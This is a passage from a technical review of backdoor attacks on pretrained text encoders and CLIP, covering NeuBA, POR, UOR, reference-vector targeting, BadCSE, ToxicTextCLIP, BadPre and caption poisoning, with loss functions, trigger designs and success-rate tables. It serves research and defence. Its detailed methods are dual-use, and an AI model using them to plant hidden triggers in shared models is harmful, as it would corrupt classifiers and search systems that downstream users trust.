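The attack worked on all five encoders, though RoBERTa and DeBERTa needed more trigger insertions than the others. The clean accuracies look normal, but the comparison doesn't include unpoisoned versions of them. Shen and colleagues reported the attack to Hugging Face, which confirmed that it was a serious threat.

### NeuBA

NeuBA also ties each trigger to a vector chosen in advance, but it protects clean behaviour differently. Instead of comparing the encoder with a frozen clean copy, Zhang and colleagues continue the original pretraining on clean text and add the backdoor as an extra exercise:

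L = L_BD + L_PT

L_BD measures how far the output for a triggered text is from the target vector, and L_PT is the pretraining loss, such as that for predicting hidden words. The poisoning therefore depends on how the encoder was first trained, whereas the loss that compares the encoder with a frozen copy applies to any encoder. In later tests, Du and colleagues list NeuBA as not applicable to XLNet and BART.

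Zhang and colleagues used passages from BookCorpus and planted six triggers whose target vectors were far apart. They then fine-tuned the encoders on three binary classification tasks. The clean score is again accuracy for SST-2 and macro F1 for the other two.

| Encoder and task | ASR, first class | ASR, second class | Clean score | Clean score without poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 (positive / negative) | 100.0% | 93.0% | 93.2 | 93.6 |
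| BERT, OLID (toxic / not toxic) | 99.9% | 91.9% | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| BERT, Enron (spam / not spam) | 99.2% | 92.5% | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 96.7% | 99.7% | 95.5 | 95.4 |
| RoBERTa, OLID | 100.0% | 100.0% | 80.6 | 80.4 |
| RoBERTa, Enron | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.6 | 98.6 |

A comparison attack left the encoder unchanged and searched for words that mislead the finished classifier. Its ASR never exceeded 30.4% on these tasks, so NeuBA's success must come mainly from tampering with the encoder.

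These figures are for the best trigger for each class, averaged over five fine-tuning runs. For BERT and the "negative" class, the mean was 93.05% with a standard deviation of 13.69 percentage points, so at least one run must have fallen far below the mean. Inserting the trigger five times instead of once raised that mean to 97.49%.

Shen and colleagues got a much weaker result for NeuBA because they averaged over all six triggers. They inserted each trigger once at the start of the text. The NeuBA model that its developers published on Hugging Face averaged an ASR of 31.0%, compared with 78.3% for Shen's own attack using the same six triggers. Two versions of NeuBA that Shen's team trained themselves averaged 30.6% and 36.1%. Yet the best trigger in the published model reached 98.7%, the same as the best trigger in Shen's model. The two models differed mainly in their weakest triggers, with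 the worst reaching 6.5% in the published NeuBA model and 59.8% in Shen's.

An attacker who can try all six triggers and needs only one to work might do nearly as well with NeuBA. Targeting a particular class is less reliable, because the trigger that reaches it may not be one of the strong ones.

### A re-test on nine tasks

Zhao and colleagues ran the fullest independent re-test, planting six triggers in BERT with each method and fine-tuning it on nine tasks. The table shows the ASR in percent before they applied any defence. The clean BERT column shows how often the triggers appear to succeed without a backdoor.

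| Task | Clean BERT | NeuBA | POR-1 | POR-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 8.02 | 75.92 | 100.00 | 99.55 |
| IMDb | 9.25 | 11.15 | 99.53 | 99.67 |
| OLID | 30.90 | 87.89 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Twitter | 7.36 | 26.85 | 98.28 | 99.65 |
| Enron | 0.39 | 31.46 | 58.55 | 35.37 |
| Lingspam | 4.12 | 40.88 | 98.45 | 98.11 |
| SST-5 | 25.29 | 74.46 | 100.00 | 99.98 |
| AGNews | 5.62 | 34.75 | 78.02 | 91.39 |
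| Yelp | 12.13 | 23.80 | 80.07 | 95.43 |

The results confirm that Shen's attack works on most tasks and outperforms NeuBA, which did barely better on IMDb than no backdoor. Enron was again hard to attack, but Lingspam, the other spam dataset, was not, so spam detection itself can't be the cause.

Poisoning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.8 points on eight of the tasks. On SST-5, a task of grading film reviews on a five-point scale, it lowered accuracy by between about 1.5 and 2.2 points. Across eight families of encoder and many sets of triggers, planting the backdoor failed in only four of 440 attempts.

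### Learning the vectors instead of setting them by hand

A high ASR doesn't mean the attacker can reach every class. If all six triggers lead to "positive", each can have an ASR of 100% while the attacker has no way to produce "negative". Du and colleagues argue that hand-set vectors often have this weakness, because vectors that look well spaced to the attacker may not be well spaced for a particular encoder. In their method, UOR ("uniform and universal output representations"), training determines where the vectors go.

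UOR uses contrastive learning, which moves the outputs for similar items together and the outputs for different items apart. With n triggers there are n + 1 groups of texts, one for each trigger and one for clean texts. Let z_i be the output vector for text i and z_p the output for another text from the same group. The loss for this pair is

−log [ exp(z_i·z_p / τ) / Σ_a exp(z_i·z_a / τ) ]

where a runs over all the texts except i, and τ, the "temperature", is 0.5. The training averages this loss over all such pairs. It is low when z_i is close to the outputs from its own group and far from all the others.

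For example, suppose there are only two other texts, one from the same group as text i and one from a different group. Text i's inner product with the first is 0.9. If its inner product with the second is 0.8, the fraction is e^1.8 / (e^1.8 + e^1.6) = 0.55 and the loss is 0.60. If the second text moves away until the inner product is −0.8, the fraction rises to 0.97 and the loss falls to 0.03. The triggers' outputs therefore have to spread out to reduce the loss, even though nobody has specified a target vector.

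This loss alone would also pull the outputs for clean texts together, because clean texts form one of the groups. Du and colleagues therefore add a second loss, the squared distance between the poisoned encoder's and a clean encoder's outputs on clean texts. This is the same safeguard as the frozen copy in Shen's method. In a stronger version, they also search the vocabulary for trigger words that suit the encoder.

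Their measure of class coverage is stricter than Shen's because a class counts only if some trigger reaches it with an ASR of at least 75%. They planted six triggers for SST-5 and AGNews and 15 for the other two tasks.

| Task | Classes | NeuBA | POR-1 | POR-2 | UOR | UOR with word search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5 | 5 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| AGNews | 4 | 25% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
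| Yahoo (question topics) | 10 | 0% | 40% | 20% | 40% | 90% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 14 | 7% | 7% | 28% | 21% | 58% |

POR-2 covers half of AGNews here, compared with 95% in Shen's test. The 75% threshold explains some of the gap, and the number of triggers may also contribute. A full set of POR-2 vectors has 2, 4, 8 or 16 members, so using six or 15 triggers leaves some vectors unused and some opposite pairs incomplete, which puts POR-2 at a slight disadvantage in the re-run.

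The table also shows that the learned vectors contribute less to UOR's results than its name suggests. Without the word search, UOR clearly beats the hand-set vectors on AGNews and SST-5, ties with POR-1 on Yahoo and does worse than POR-2 on DBpedia. The large gains on tasks with many classes appear only with the word search.

The pattern is similar on six two-class tasks, for which Du and colleagues planted three triggers. With POR-1, the attacker could force either class only on SST-2, and with POR-2, only on IMDb. With UOR, the attacker could do so on three tasks without the word search and on all six with it. Clean accuracy stayed within about 0.8 points of the unpoisoned BERT's.

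UOR also worked on other encoders. With XLNet, BART, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, both versions covered at least three of the four AGNews classes, whereas the hand-set vectors usually covered two. UOR without the word search also worked with prompt-tuning, in which the user trains only a few extra input vectors and leaves the encoder's weights unchanged. It covered all four AGNews classes and four of the five SST-5 classes.

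Tasks other than text classification were harder. On Swag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, UOR with the word search could force a particular option only 33.87% of the time, compared with 6.74% for a clean encoder. For named entity recognition, Du and colleagues changed only the output for the trigger word, so that the classifier would mistake that word for a name. This differs from Shen's version of the attack, which hides real names in the text. Six triggers reached three of the entity labels.

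UOR spreads the triggers over more classes, but Du and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker still can't know beforehand which trigger will lead to which class. Later researchers have used these attacks mainly to test defences. *Obliviate* (2024) tests its defence against UOR on BERT and RoBERTa with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of weights. *Patronus* (December 2025) still uses NeuBA and Shen's two sets of vectors as its standard attacks.

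## Reference texts and the choice of a target class

An attacker who ties a trigger to an arbitrary vector can't choose in advance which class the trigger will produce. To target a particular class, such as "not spam", the attacker can instead tie the trigger to a vector close to the encoder's embeddings of ordinary texts in that class. A classification head that has learned to recognise those texts will probably assign triggered texts to the same class.

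### Averaging clean examples into a target

The attacker collects n clean examples of the wanted class, the reference texts x_1 to x_n, and runs them through the frozen clean copy of the encoder. If f(x) is that copy's output for a text x, the reference vector is the average

r = (1/n) · Σ_i f(x_i)

A second copy, g, starts out identical to f. The attacker trains it to minimise

L = L_clean + β · L_trigger

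L_clean = average of d(g(x), f(x)) over clean texts x

L_trigger = average of d(g(x ⊕ t), r) over texts x with the trigger t inserted

where d measures the distance between two vectors and β sets how much the backdoor counts against normal behaviour. Zhao and colleagues give attacks with predefined vectors the same two-part form, a utility loss plus an effectiveness loss. Putting V in place of r gives the core of the attack by Shen and colleagues, who also hold the other tokens' outputs in place.

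In their attack, the clean loss keeps the encoder usable. When the attack uses a reference vector r, the clean loss also keeps the poisoned encoder's outputs for clean examples of the wanted class near r. The user's head learns the class from those outputs, so if they drifted away from r, the head might not assign r to that class. The equivalent attack on image encoders, *BadEncoder* (2021), uses reference images. In its description of that attack, *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) lists an unchanged output for the reference image as a separate condition from unchanged outputs for other clean images.

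### The same vector under two tasks

Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers per text, and the attacker's reference texts are three customer complaints with the vectors (0.9, 0.1), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.8, −0.1). Their average is r = (0.8, 0.1).

One user trains a head to recognise complaints and gets w = (1, 0) and b = −0.5, where a positive score means "complaint". Another user downloads the same encoder to find messages about delivery and gets w = (0, 1) and b = −0.2, where a positive score means "about delivery".

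| Vector | Complaint score | Delivery score |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (0.8, −0.1) | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| r = (0.8, 0.1) | 0.3 | −0.1 |

The first user's classifier labels any message containing the trigger as a complaint, as the attacker intended. The second user's classifier labels the same messages as not about delivery, a result the attacker didn't choose. A text's class depends on the classification task, so the attacker has to guess which task the user will choose.

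In both columns, the score for r is the average of the three scores above it. This holds for any linear head, because averaging the vectors and averaging the scores give the same result. So if a head puts every reference text in the wanted class, it also puts r there. The same is true with more than two classes, because the wanted class outscores every other class on each reference text and therefore on average. This guarantee doesn't apply to the delivery head, because the reference texts fall on both sides of its boundary.

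The argument is limited because a BERT pooler or the first layer of a RoBERTa head applies tanh before the final scores, and the average of several tanh values isn't the tanh of the average input. Fine-tuning also changes both the encoder's outputs and the head, so a guarantee derived from the clean copy may no longer hold.

The choice of d also matters, because cosine similarity compares only directions. The vector (0.4, 0.05) points the same way as r, so a loss based on cosine similarity is minimal there, yet the complaint head's score is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. Several papers report high similarity to the target as success, but this does not establish the attack success rate (ASR), which must be measured on a classifier.

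### A single text as the target

The clearest published version of this objective comes from work on image generation, where the attacker needs only one reference text. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) poisons the CLIP text encoder, which Stable Diffusion uses to interpret prompts. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors.

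The attacker chooses a target prompt and embeds it with the frozen clean encoder. Training then moves the poisoned encoder's output for any prompt containing the trigger towards that embedding, while a second loss keeps its outputs for clean prompts close to the clean encoder's. In a variant of the attack, the target is the clean embedding of the user's own prompt with an attribute added, such as a black-and-white style, so the picture keeps its subject and only that attribute changes.

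Any collection of English texts can be used for the training, and planting one backdoor took about 100 seconds on one graphics processor. Struppek and colleagues also planted 32 backdoors in one encoder, each with its own target prompt. All 32 worked, although the triggered outputs matched their targets less closely than with a single backdoor. They then put this encoder, unmodified, into an image search system and ran the same query 32 times, changing only the trigger character. The search returned pictures close to each target prompt. Some generated images, however, still showed traces of the user's original prompt.

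*Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (2024) trains a text encoder with the same two losses and a frozen clean encoder. Neither attack had to survive much fine-tuning, because applications built on CLIP usually don't fine-tune the text encoder, as Struppek and colleagues point out. An image generator also has no classes, so these experiments show that an attacker can move a text's embedding to a chosen place, but not how a classifier would label that text.

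### BadCSE

In *Apple of Sodom*, Chen, Xin and colleagues (2022) trained BERT to map inputs containing a trigger to the embedding of a chosen sentence, then tested the attack on classifiers. In their scenario, a third party further trains a clean BERT to produce better sentence embeddings, plants a backdoor during that training and shares the model.

Users would have a reason to download it. The STS-B benchmark compares an encoder's similarity scores for sentence pairs with human judgements. BERT's raw [CLS] output reaches a rank correlation of 49.86 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. SimCSE, which uses contrastive learning as UOR does, raises this to 82.86 without labelled data and 86.31 with it.

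Without labels, SimCSE encodes each sentence twice, randomly switching off parts of the network so that the two vectors differ slightly, and trains the encoder to pull them together. With labels, it pulls each sentence towards one that follows from it and pushes it away from one that contradicts it. The BadCSE attack inserts a trigger into 10% of the training sentences and pairs each of them with the same text: "This is simply the most fun you 'll ever have with a documentary!" In the labelled version, it also pushes each triggered sentence away from its original partner.

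BadCSE therefore differs from the general objective in using a single reference text and no frozen copy to keep the embeddings of clean texts from changing. Ordinary SimCSE training improves those embeddings, and the target sentence's embedding changes too.

Chen and colleagues report a targeted success rate of over 91% with a utility loss of 1.4%. This rate measures how closely the embeddings of triggered sentences match the target sentence's embedding, not the share of texts on which the attack succeeds. On the STS-B and SICK-R benchmarks, the version without labels reaches 91.58% and 93.81%, and the version with labels reaches 97.34% and 98.05%. The paper defines the rate in two ways. One is a rank correlation with human scores that are all set to 5, which is impossible to compute because a constant has no ranking. The other is the similarity between the two texts, which is probably what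 the paper reports.

The 1.4% matches the average of four differences, in correlation points, between BadCSE and clean SimCSE. Trained without labels, BadCSE lost 4.4 points on STS-B and 2.2 on SICK-R. Trained with labels, it lost 0.2 on STS-B and gained 1.0 on SICK-R, so someone comparing it with a clean SimCSE model would see nothing wrong.

To test classification, Chen and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a logistic regression head for each of six tasks. They defined the attacker's class as the class the head assigned to the target sentence. The table gives the results for the version with labels.

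| Task | Attacker's class | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | positive | 100% |
| MR (film reviews) | positive | 98.63% |
| CR (product reviews) | positive | 91.73% |
| MPQA (opinions) | positive | 100% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | paraphrase | 99.86% |
| SUBJ (subjective or objective) | subjective | 57.06% |

The average is 91.2%. This is an actual success rate, unlike the similar figure for embeddings, but the MRPC and SUBJ results need careful interpretation. For MRPC, the tester paired each triggered text with the target sentence and checked whether the classifier labelled them as paraphrases. This confirms that their embeddings are close, but not that the trigger disrupts the comparison of other sentence pairs. On SUBJ, the attack may have had very little effect. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the same triggered texts get the attacker's class with a clean encoder.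 If they counted texts from both classes, a trigger with no effect would score around 50% on a balanced task.

The film-review results may also overstate how well the attack works. The target sentence is about a documentary, and the space in "you 'll" is typical of the preprocessed reviews in SST-2, so the sentence may come from the same kind of data as the test. Results for the version trained without labels varied even more by task, with an ASR of 96.82% on SST-2 but 35.46% on CR and 40.12% on SUBJ.

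Chen and colleagues explain the SUBJ result by the target sentence's position. The head classified it as subjective with low confidence, so it lay close to the boundary and small deviations could push a triggered text to the other side. They tested this with four groups of target sentences, which clean classifiers for SST-2 and SUBJ had assigned to a class with high confidence (over 0.9) or low confidence (under 0.6). When confidence was high for a task, the ASR on that task exceeded 95%. Across all target sentences and tasks, the ASR ranged from 57% to 100% and was lowest for sentences on which both classifiers had low confidence. An attacker who doesn't know the task can't run this check, and a sentence that suits one task may lie on the boundary of another.

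The paper describes the backdoor as resistant to fine-tuning, but its experiments only trained new heads on frozen embeddings. They did not test whether the backdoor survives when the user also updates the encoder.

BadCSE also has an untargeted version, which moves each triggered sentence to the negative of its own clean embedding, so there is no common target. On STS-B with labels, inserting a trigger changed the correlation with human judgements from 85.66 to −82.21, which means the encoder now rated similar sentences as dissimilar and vice versa. On product reviews, a classifier's accuracy on triggered texts fell from 88.87% to 19.28%, far worse than guessing, so the head was mostly reversing the correct label. This version suits an attacker who wants errors of any kind, but it can't send all triggered texts to one class.

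### Where reference texts can come from

BadCSE's dependence on one sentence is a reason to average over many, because the quirks of individual texts partly cancel out. The average still keeps whatever the texts have in common, including features unrelated to the class.

An existing labelled dataset is the most direct source of reference texts, because its texts are already sorted by class and vary a good deal. But the labels follow that dataset's own definition of the class, and the texts reflect where they were collected. An average over the Enron emails, for example, would represent one company's correspondence as much as legitimate email in general. Text length may be a similar problem, as it was for embedding poisoning, but nobody seems to have measured whether a reference vector built from short texts fails to represent long texts in the same class.

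Web text covers many more classes and varies more in length and style than any single dataset, but finding enough of it that fits a given class is hard. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched a million web captions for the classes of ImageNet, a standard set of image categories. They found fewer than 30 suitable captions for more than half of the classes. Many captions that name the class are mostly about something else. A caption about a hare may chiefly describe the field it sits in, and an average over such captions would partly represent fields. For the two classes they examined, "hare" and "bucket", more than half of the captions had surroundings that matched the class poorly.

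Hand-written sentences avoid the search, and the writer can make sure each one expresses the class. But the sentences vary little, because one person writes in one style and soon runs out of ideas. The common shortcut is to fill the class name into a template, as in "a photo of a hare". *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* built target captions this way for the poisoned models used to test its detector.

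Yao and colleagues measured how many templates it takes to get a steady average. They drew random sets of templates for a class, averaged the embeddings within each set, and computed the cosine distance between the averages.

| Templates per average | Mean distance between averages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.177 |
| 5 | 0.073 |
| 10 | 0.016 |
| 20 | 0.008 |
| 40 | 0.003 |
| 60 | 0.001 |

The conclusion that 20 templates are enough comes from CLIP, whose training captions often look like the templates, so it may not carry over to BERT. Averaging over more templates always reduces variation, but the average can still be far from the embeddings of real texts in the class. Templates repeat the class name in short, neutral sentences, whereas a real complaint may never contain the word "complaint".

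The remaining source is a language model that writes examples from a description of the class. It can produce any number of texts, and the description can specify their length and style. However, the texts will likely differ from what people write. A model asked for complaints may produce clear, well-spelled messages that state the problem in the first sentence, but no sarcastic or rambling ones. The reference vector would then represent only part of the class. Generated texts also tend to be similar, so a thousand of them may contribute no more variety than a few dozen human ones.

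Measurements that would settle these points are scarce. No published attack on a text-only encoder appears to build its reference vector from texts written by a language model, although attackers have used generated text as the trigger and defenders have used it to probe suspect models. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (2025), a paper on protecting commercial embedding services, describes backdoor research on embedding models as at an early stage. The closest evidence on generated texts comes from Yao and colleagues' experiments on CLIP.

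### ToxicTextCLIP

Yao and colleagues study the weakest kind of attacker, who can only add image-caption pairs to the public data on which somebody else trains CLIP. This attacker can't set a reference vector, but well-chosen captions can have a similar effect. If the data repeatedly pairs a picture of one thing with captions describing another class, training pulls the picture's vector towards the region containing that class's text vectors.

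The method alternates between selecting captions and generating new ones. The selection step separates the words that identify the class from those that describe the surroundings, and gives priority to captions whose surroundings also suit the class. The generation step combines the embedding of a selected caption with some information from its picture, and a small transformer turns the result into several new captions. A filter then keeps the captions that share the fewest words with those already chosen. The generator can only partly replace a language model, because it works from existing captions and pictures and never receives a written description of the class.

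The experiments use CLIP models trained on a million image-caption pairs from each of two web collections, CC3M and YFCC. The baseline for the single-image attack is an earlier method that reuses existing captions. The baseline for the two backdoor attacks attaches the same trigger to random captions. Hit@1 is the share of triggered queries for which the top search result is an image of the attacker's target class.

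| Attack and measure | Data | Comparison | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single image, ASR | CC3M | 62.50% | 95.83% |
| Single image, ASR | YFCC | 66.67% | 91.67% |
| Trigger word, Hit@1 | CC3M | 72.13% | 92.66% |
| Trigger word, Hit@1 | YFCC | 50.47% | 70.62% |
| Trigger sentence, Hit@1 | CC3M | 64.41% | 98.68% |
| Trigger sentence, Hit@1 | YFCC | 67.04% | 79.10% |

Without an attack, Hit@1 was 0.38%. Accuracy on clean images barely changed on CC3M, but it was already low, at about 33%, because a million pairs is little data for CLIP.

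The 95.83% and 98.68% figures measure different things. The 95.83% means that the attack worked on 23 of 24 images, compared with 15 for the earlier method. The captions in that attack describe the target class, but those in the backdoor attacks do not. Yao and colleagues paired pictures of boats with captions from other classes and added the trigger to those captions, so that the captions would have only the trigger in common. The 98.68% therefore measures how well good captions carry a trigger and has little to do with the quality of target-class text.

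The method's two steps, selection and generation, both contributed to the single-image result on CC3M, where leaving out either one lowered the result by two or three of the 24 images. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which omission had the larger effect, but a difference of one image wouldn't mean much. The difference is clearer in the trigger-word attack, where selection without generation reached 81.32% and generation without selection reached only 65.26%. The latter is worse than random captions, so generating more text from poorly chosen examples evidently doesn't help.

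Variety mattered at least as much as the choice of examples. With standard decoding and no filter, only 56% of the two-word sequences in the generated captions were distinct, and the single-image attack worked on 18 of 24 images. Adding the filter for overlapping captions raised the number of successful attacks to 22. Combining the filter with a decoding method that favours diverse outputs raised it to 23, with 97% of two-word sequences distinct. In the trigger-sentence attack, the filter alone raised Hit@1 from 83.27% to 96.52%.

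The generated captions also differed in style from real ones. Their perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, was 409, compared with 755 for web captions. Yao and colleagues treat the lower perplexity as a sign of quality, since web captions are often ungrammatical. It could be a drawback for a reference vector, because if the user's texts are as untidy as web captions, an average over the smoother generated ones may be offset from the embeddings of the user's texts.

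### Checking whether reference texts cluster

A reference vector is only meaningful if the encoder gives similar vectors to the texts used to compute it. The simplest measure of this is each text's cosine similarity to r, which is about 1.00, 0.96 and 0.97 for the three complaints in the worked example. High values mean little on their own, because even a clean BERT gives ordinary texts fairly similar vectors. They are more useful when compared with the values for texts from other classes, embedded by the same encoder with the same kind of pooling.

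Texts can also cluster because of their form rather than their content. Twenty sentences from one template share most of their words, and texts from one language model share a style. A researcher can check for this by writing texts for a different class in the same template or style. If those lie just as close to r, the cluster reflects form more than content. A second test is whether human-written examples of the target class, taken from an unrelated source, lie closer to r than human-written examples of other classes.

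Yao and colleagues support their generated captions with a plot in which these captions cluster more tightly around their class centres than the original captions do. The plot is weaker evidence than it looks, because two dimensions distort the distances between vectors with hundreds of dimensions, and because they had already used CLIP embeddings in selecting the captions the generator worked from.

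A researcher can get a more relevant measure by training a head on independent labelled data and checking how confidently it classifies each reference text. This confidence predicted success in the BadCSE experiments, but it applies only to that head's task. The delivery head still assigns the three complaints to different classes, even though they form a tight cluster by any measure.

### Clean texts close to the target

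The general objective assumes that clean texts keep their old embeddings, but L_clean is an average, so it can be small even when a few embeddings change a lot. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) looked for such changes in CLIP text encoders that they poisoned with the attribute variant of Struppek's attack. They ran the same trigger-free prompts through the clean and the poisoned encoder and measured drift as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two outputs.

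Prompts related to the attacker's target drifted more than neutral ones. With a black-and-white style as the target, the average drift of related prompts was 9.43 times that of neutral prompts. The ratio was 3.17 for a blurry style and 1.50 for a dog. Chen and Zhu explain this by the conflict between the two losses. Training has to fit all the triggered texts into a region that clean texts already occupy, which displaces the clean texts around the target.

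The poisoned model produced a colour image when a prompt without a trigger requested a black-and-white photo of a cat. Pictures matched prompts about black-and-white photos significantly less well than before the poisoning, while results for neutral prompts hardly changed. General tests miss this because few of their prompts concern the target style. With the dog as the target, Chen and Zhu found no significant difference in how well pictures matched their prompts. The effect was also small in an attack that trained only the vector of one placeholder token. That fits the earlier finding that changing a single word vector does not affect texts without that word.

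A ratio of 9.43 can still mean a modest shift if the neutral prompts barely moved, and nobody seems to have repeated the measurement on BERT with a text classifier. If the effect carries over, it would matter more for a reference vector than for an arbitrary one, because the clean texts closest to r are real examples of the wanted class, and the user's head learns the class from them. A user who checks only overall accuracy could miss a drop in accuracy on that class, especially if the class is rare. Measuring accuracy separately for each class would be more likely to reveal it.

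## Poisoned training examples without a target vector

Attacks with a fixed target vector need an extra term in the training loss. In *BadPre*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) kept BERT's ordinary loss and changed only the training examples. They trained BERT to predict wrong words whenever a sentence contained a trigger, without specifying a target vector or class.

BadPre falls between data poisoning and model poisoning as Fendley and colleagues define them, because the attacker publishes a finished encoder but trains it with the ordinary procedure.

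### Wrong answers in the masked-word exercise

When BERT predicts a hidden word, a prediction layer turns the output vector for the blank into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The loss for that blank is

−log p(answer)

where the answer is the hidden word. To predict "slow" in "The service was ___", the vector at the blank has to summarise the surrounding words, which is how the encoder learns to represent context.

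Chen and colleagues took sentences from English Wikipedia, inserted a rare letter string at a random position in each, and replaced the correct answer with a random word from the training text. They mixed these sentences with untouched ones and trained BERT further on the mixture. The untouched sentences keep their correct answers, so training on them preserves the encoder's normal behaviour without a frozen clean copy.

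Suppose the vocabulary has four words, and the encoder gives the word that fits the context a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. When the answer is the correct word, the loss is −ln 0.97 = 0.03. When the answer is equally likely to be any of the four words, the average loss is 0.25 × 0.03 + 0.75 × 4.61 = 3.46. An encoder that ignores the context and gives every word 25% has a loss of 1.39. Training on triggered sentences therefore pushes the encoder to ignore the context when the trigger is present.

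This loss applies to the blanks, not to the [CLS] output that a classifier reads. But the same layers compute both outputs, and [CLS] gets its information about the text from the other tokens. Chen and colleagues expected that if the encoder represented triggered text wrongly, models built on it would make wrong predictions for that text in most tasks. They measured only the final predictions, so the effect on the [CLS] vector is an inference.

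### Results on ten tasks

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned encoder on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, and on question answering and named entity recognition. On clean text, it scored within about one point of an unpoisoned BERT on eight of the ten tasks. It scored about three points lower on question answering and five lower on RTE, a small dataset for judging whether one text follows from another.

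The next table gives the scores on text with a trigger. For tasks with two input texts, the trigger is in the first.

| Task | Measure | Clean encoder | Poisoned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | Matthews correlation | 32.30 | 0 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | accuracy | 92.20 | 51.26 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | accuracy | 81.37 | 31.62 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | accuracy | 86.59 | 54.34 |
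| STS-B (sentence similarity) | Pearson correlation | 87.95 | 60.11 |
| MNLI (inference, three classes) | accuracy | 83.92 | 33.02 |
| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | accuracy | 90.06 | 50.54 |
| RTE (inference, two classes) | accuracy | 66.43 | 47.29 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (question answering) | F1 | 74.95 | 60.94 |
| CoNLL-2003 (named entities) | task score | 87.95 | 40.94 |

The backdoor reduces the accuracy of several classifiers to roughly chance, about 50% with two classes and 33% with three. This makes the predictions unreliable, but it doesn't let the attacker choose which class a classifier predicts. Chen and colleagues report no attack success rate (ASR) for any particular class.

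On some tasks, the classifier may still be giving all triggered texts the same label. Its F1 score on MRPC fell to zero, so it correctly identified no paraphrases. Its accuracy was 31.62% whichever of the two texts contained the trigger, as if it always answered "not a paraphrase". A constant answer would also explain the score of zero on CoLA. The QQP results don't fit this explanation, because always answering "duplicate" with an accuracy of 54.34% would give an F1 score of 70.4, and the reported score is 61.67. Even where the answer is constant, the attacker can't choose which label it is.

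The CoLA result also overstates the backdoor's effect. The trigger alone lowered the clean encoder's score from 54.17 to 32.30, presumably because adding a nonsense string makes a grammatical sentence ungrammatical. On most other tasks, the trigger had little effect on the clean encoder.

Chen and colleagues don't report what share of the sentences they poisoned, which makes their attack hard to compare with later work on small amounts of poisoned data. They report that an input filter that removes out-of-place words restored normal accuracy in one test but was much less effective when they varied how they inserted the triggers.

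### Why antonyms did not transfer

In a second version, Chen and colleagues replaced the correct answer with its antonym, so that "slow" might become "fast". To their surprise, the backdoor did not carry over to any of the eight GLUE tasks. Accuracy was 92.32% on SST-2 and fell only from 82.35% to 78.92% on MRPC.

They hypothesize that if a word fits a context, so does its antonym. For example, both "slow" and "fast" can complete "The service was ___". They cite a similar finding that word2vec, an older method of learning word vectors from context, distinguishes synonyms from antonyms poorly. An encoder could therefore learn the antonym answers without changing its representations much.

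A related reason comes from the loss. To predict "fast" when the missing word is "slow", the encoder must still infer "slow" from the context. The vector at the blank must therefore keep this information, which a classifier can still use. Training on random answers makes the same information useless for the prediction.

Chen and colleagues didn't test the hypothesis directly, and some of the antonym results look odd. The CoLA score is 54.86, although the trigger alone cut the clean encoder's score to 32.30. The two STS-B scores, 87.91 and 87.50, are identical to those of the randomly poisoned encoder on clean text. Some of the figures may therefore come from text without a trigger. If so, they don't show whether the backdoor transferred.

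### Mismatched captions in CLIP

Poisoned examples can also move a text's vector to a place the attacker chooses if training pairs each text with something else. BadCSE does this by pairing triggered sentences with one fixed sentence. CLIP's training also uses pairs, matching captions with images.

Yang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, studied an attacker who can add image-caption pairs to the training data but cannot control the training. They fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP on a dataset in which some captions about sheep were paired with pictures of aeroplanes. The attack has no trigger word and is meant to make an image search return aeroplanes for any caption about sheep.

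The attack needed only 125 mismatched pairs, or 0.08% of the data. Afterwards, 86.4% of the sheep captions returned an aeroplane among the top five pictures, compared with 8.8% of randomly chosen captions. On a second dataset, with 0.24% of the pairs poisoned, 51.6% of captions about boats returned a dog among the top ten pictures, compared with 11.6% of random captions. But the top-ranked picture was a dog for only 1.2% of the boat captions, slightly less often than for random captions. Ordinary searches worked about as well as before on both datasets.

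Yang and colleagues then froze one encoder at a time to find out which was responsible. The table gives the sheep results.

| Encoders that could learn | Aeroplane ranked first | Average rank of the first aeroplane |
|---|---|---|
| Text and image | 28.0% | 2.2 |
| Text only | 25.6% | 3.5 |
| Image only | 20.0% | 3.0 |

Changing the text encoder alone is therefore enough. When the image encoder is frozen, the aeroplane pictures have fixed vectors, and training moves the vectors of the sheep captions towards them. These fixed vectors serve much like a reference vector, but the attacker supplies them through the data, without changing the loss.

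When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned model on clean pairs from another dataset, the share of sheep captions with an aeroplane in the top ten fell from 93.6% to 3.2% after 50 batches of 128 pairs. The effect probably faded so quickly largely because the attack used no trigger. The clean dataset includes captions about sheep, and each one pulls such captions back towards pictures of sheep. A rare trigger word, such as those in the caption attacks by Yao and colleagues, would hardly ever appear in clean data, so little can be learned from this experiment about how long such a backdoor would last.

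### Poisoning a small part of a pretraining corpus

Many text models learn from plain web text, which almost anyone can add to. Most research on attackers who control only a small part of this text concerns generative models, which learn to predict the next token. After pretraining, developers usually train these models on example conversations, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They often then use direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. A backdoor has to survive both stages to affect the finished product.

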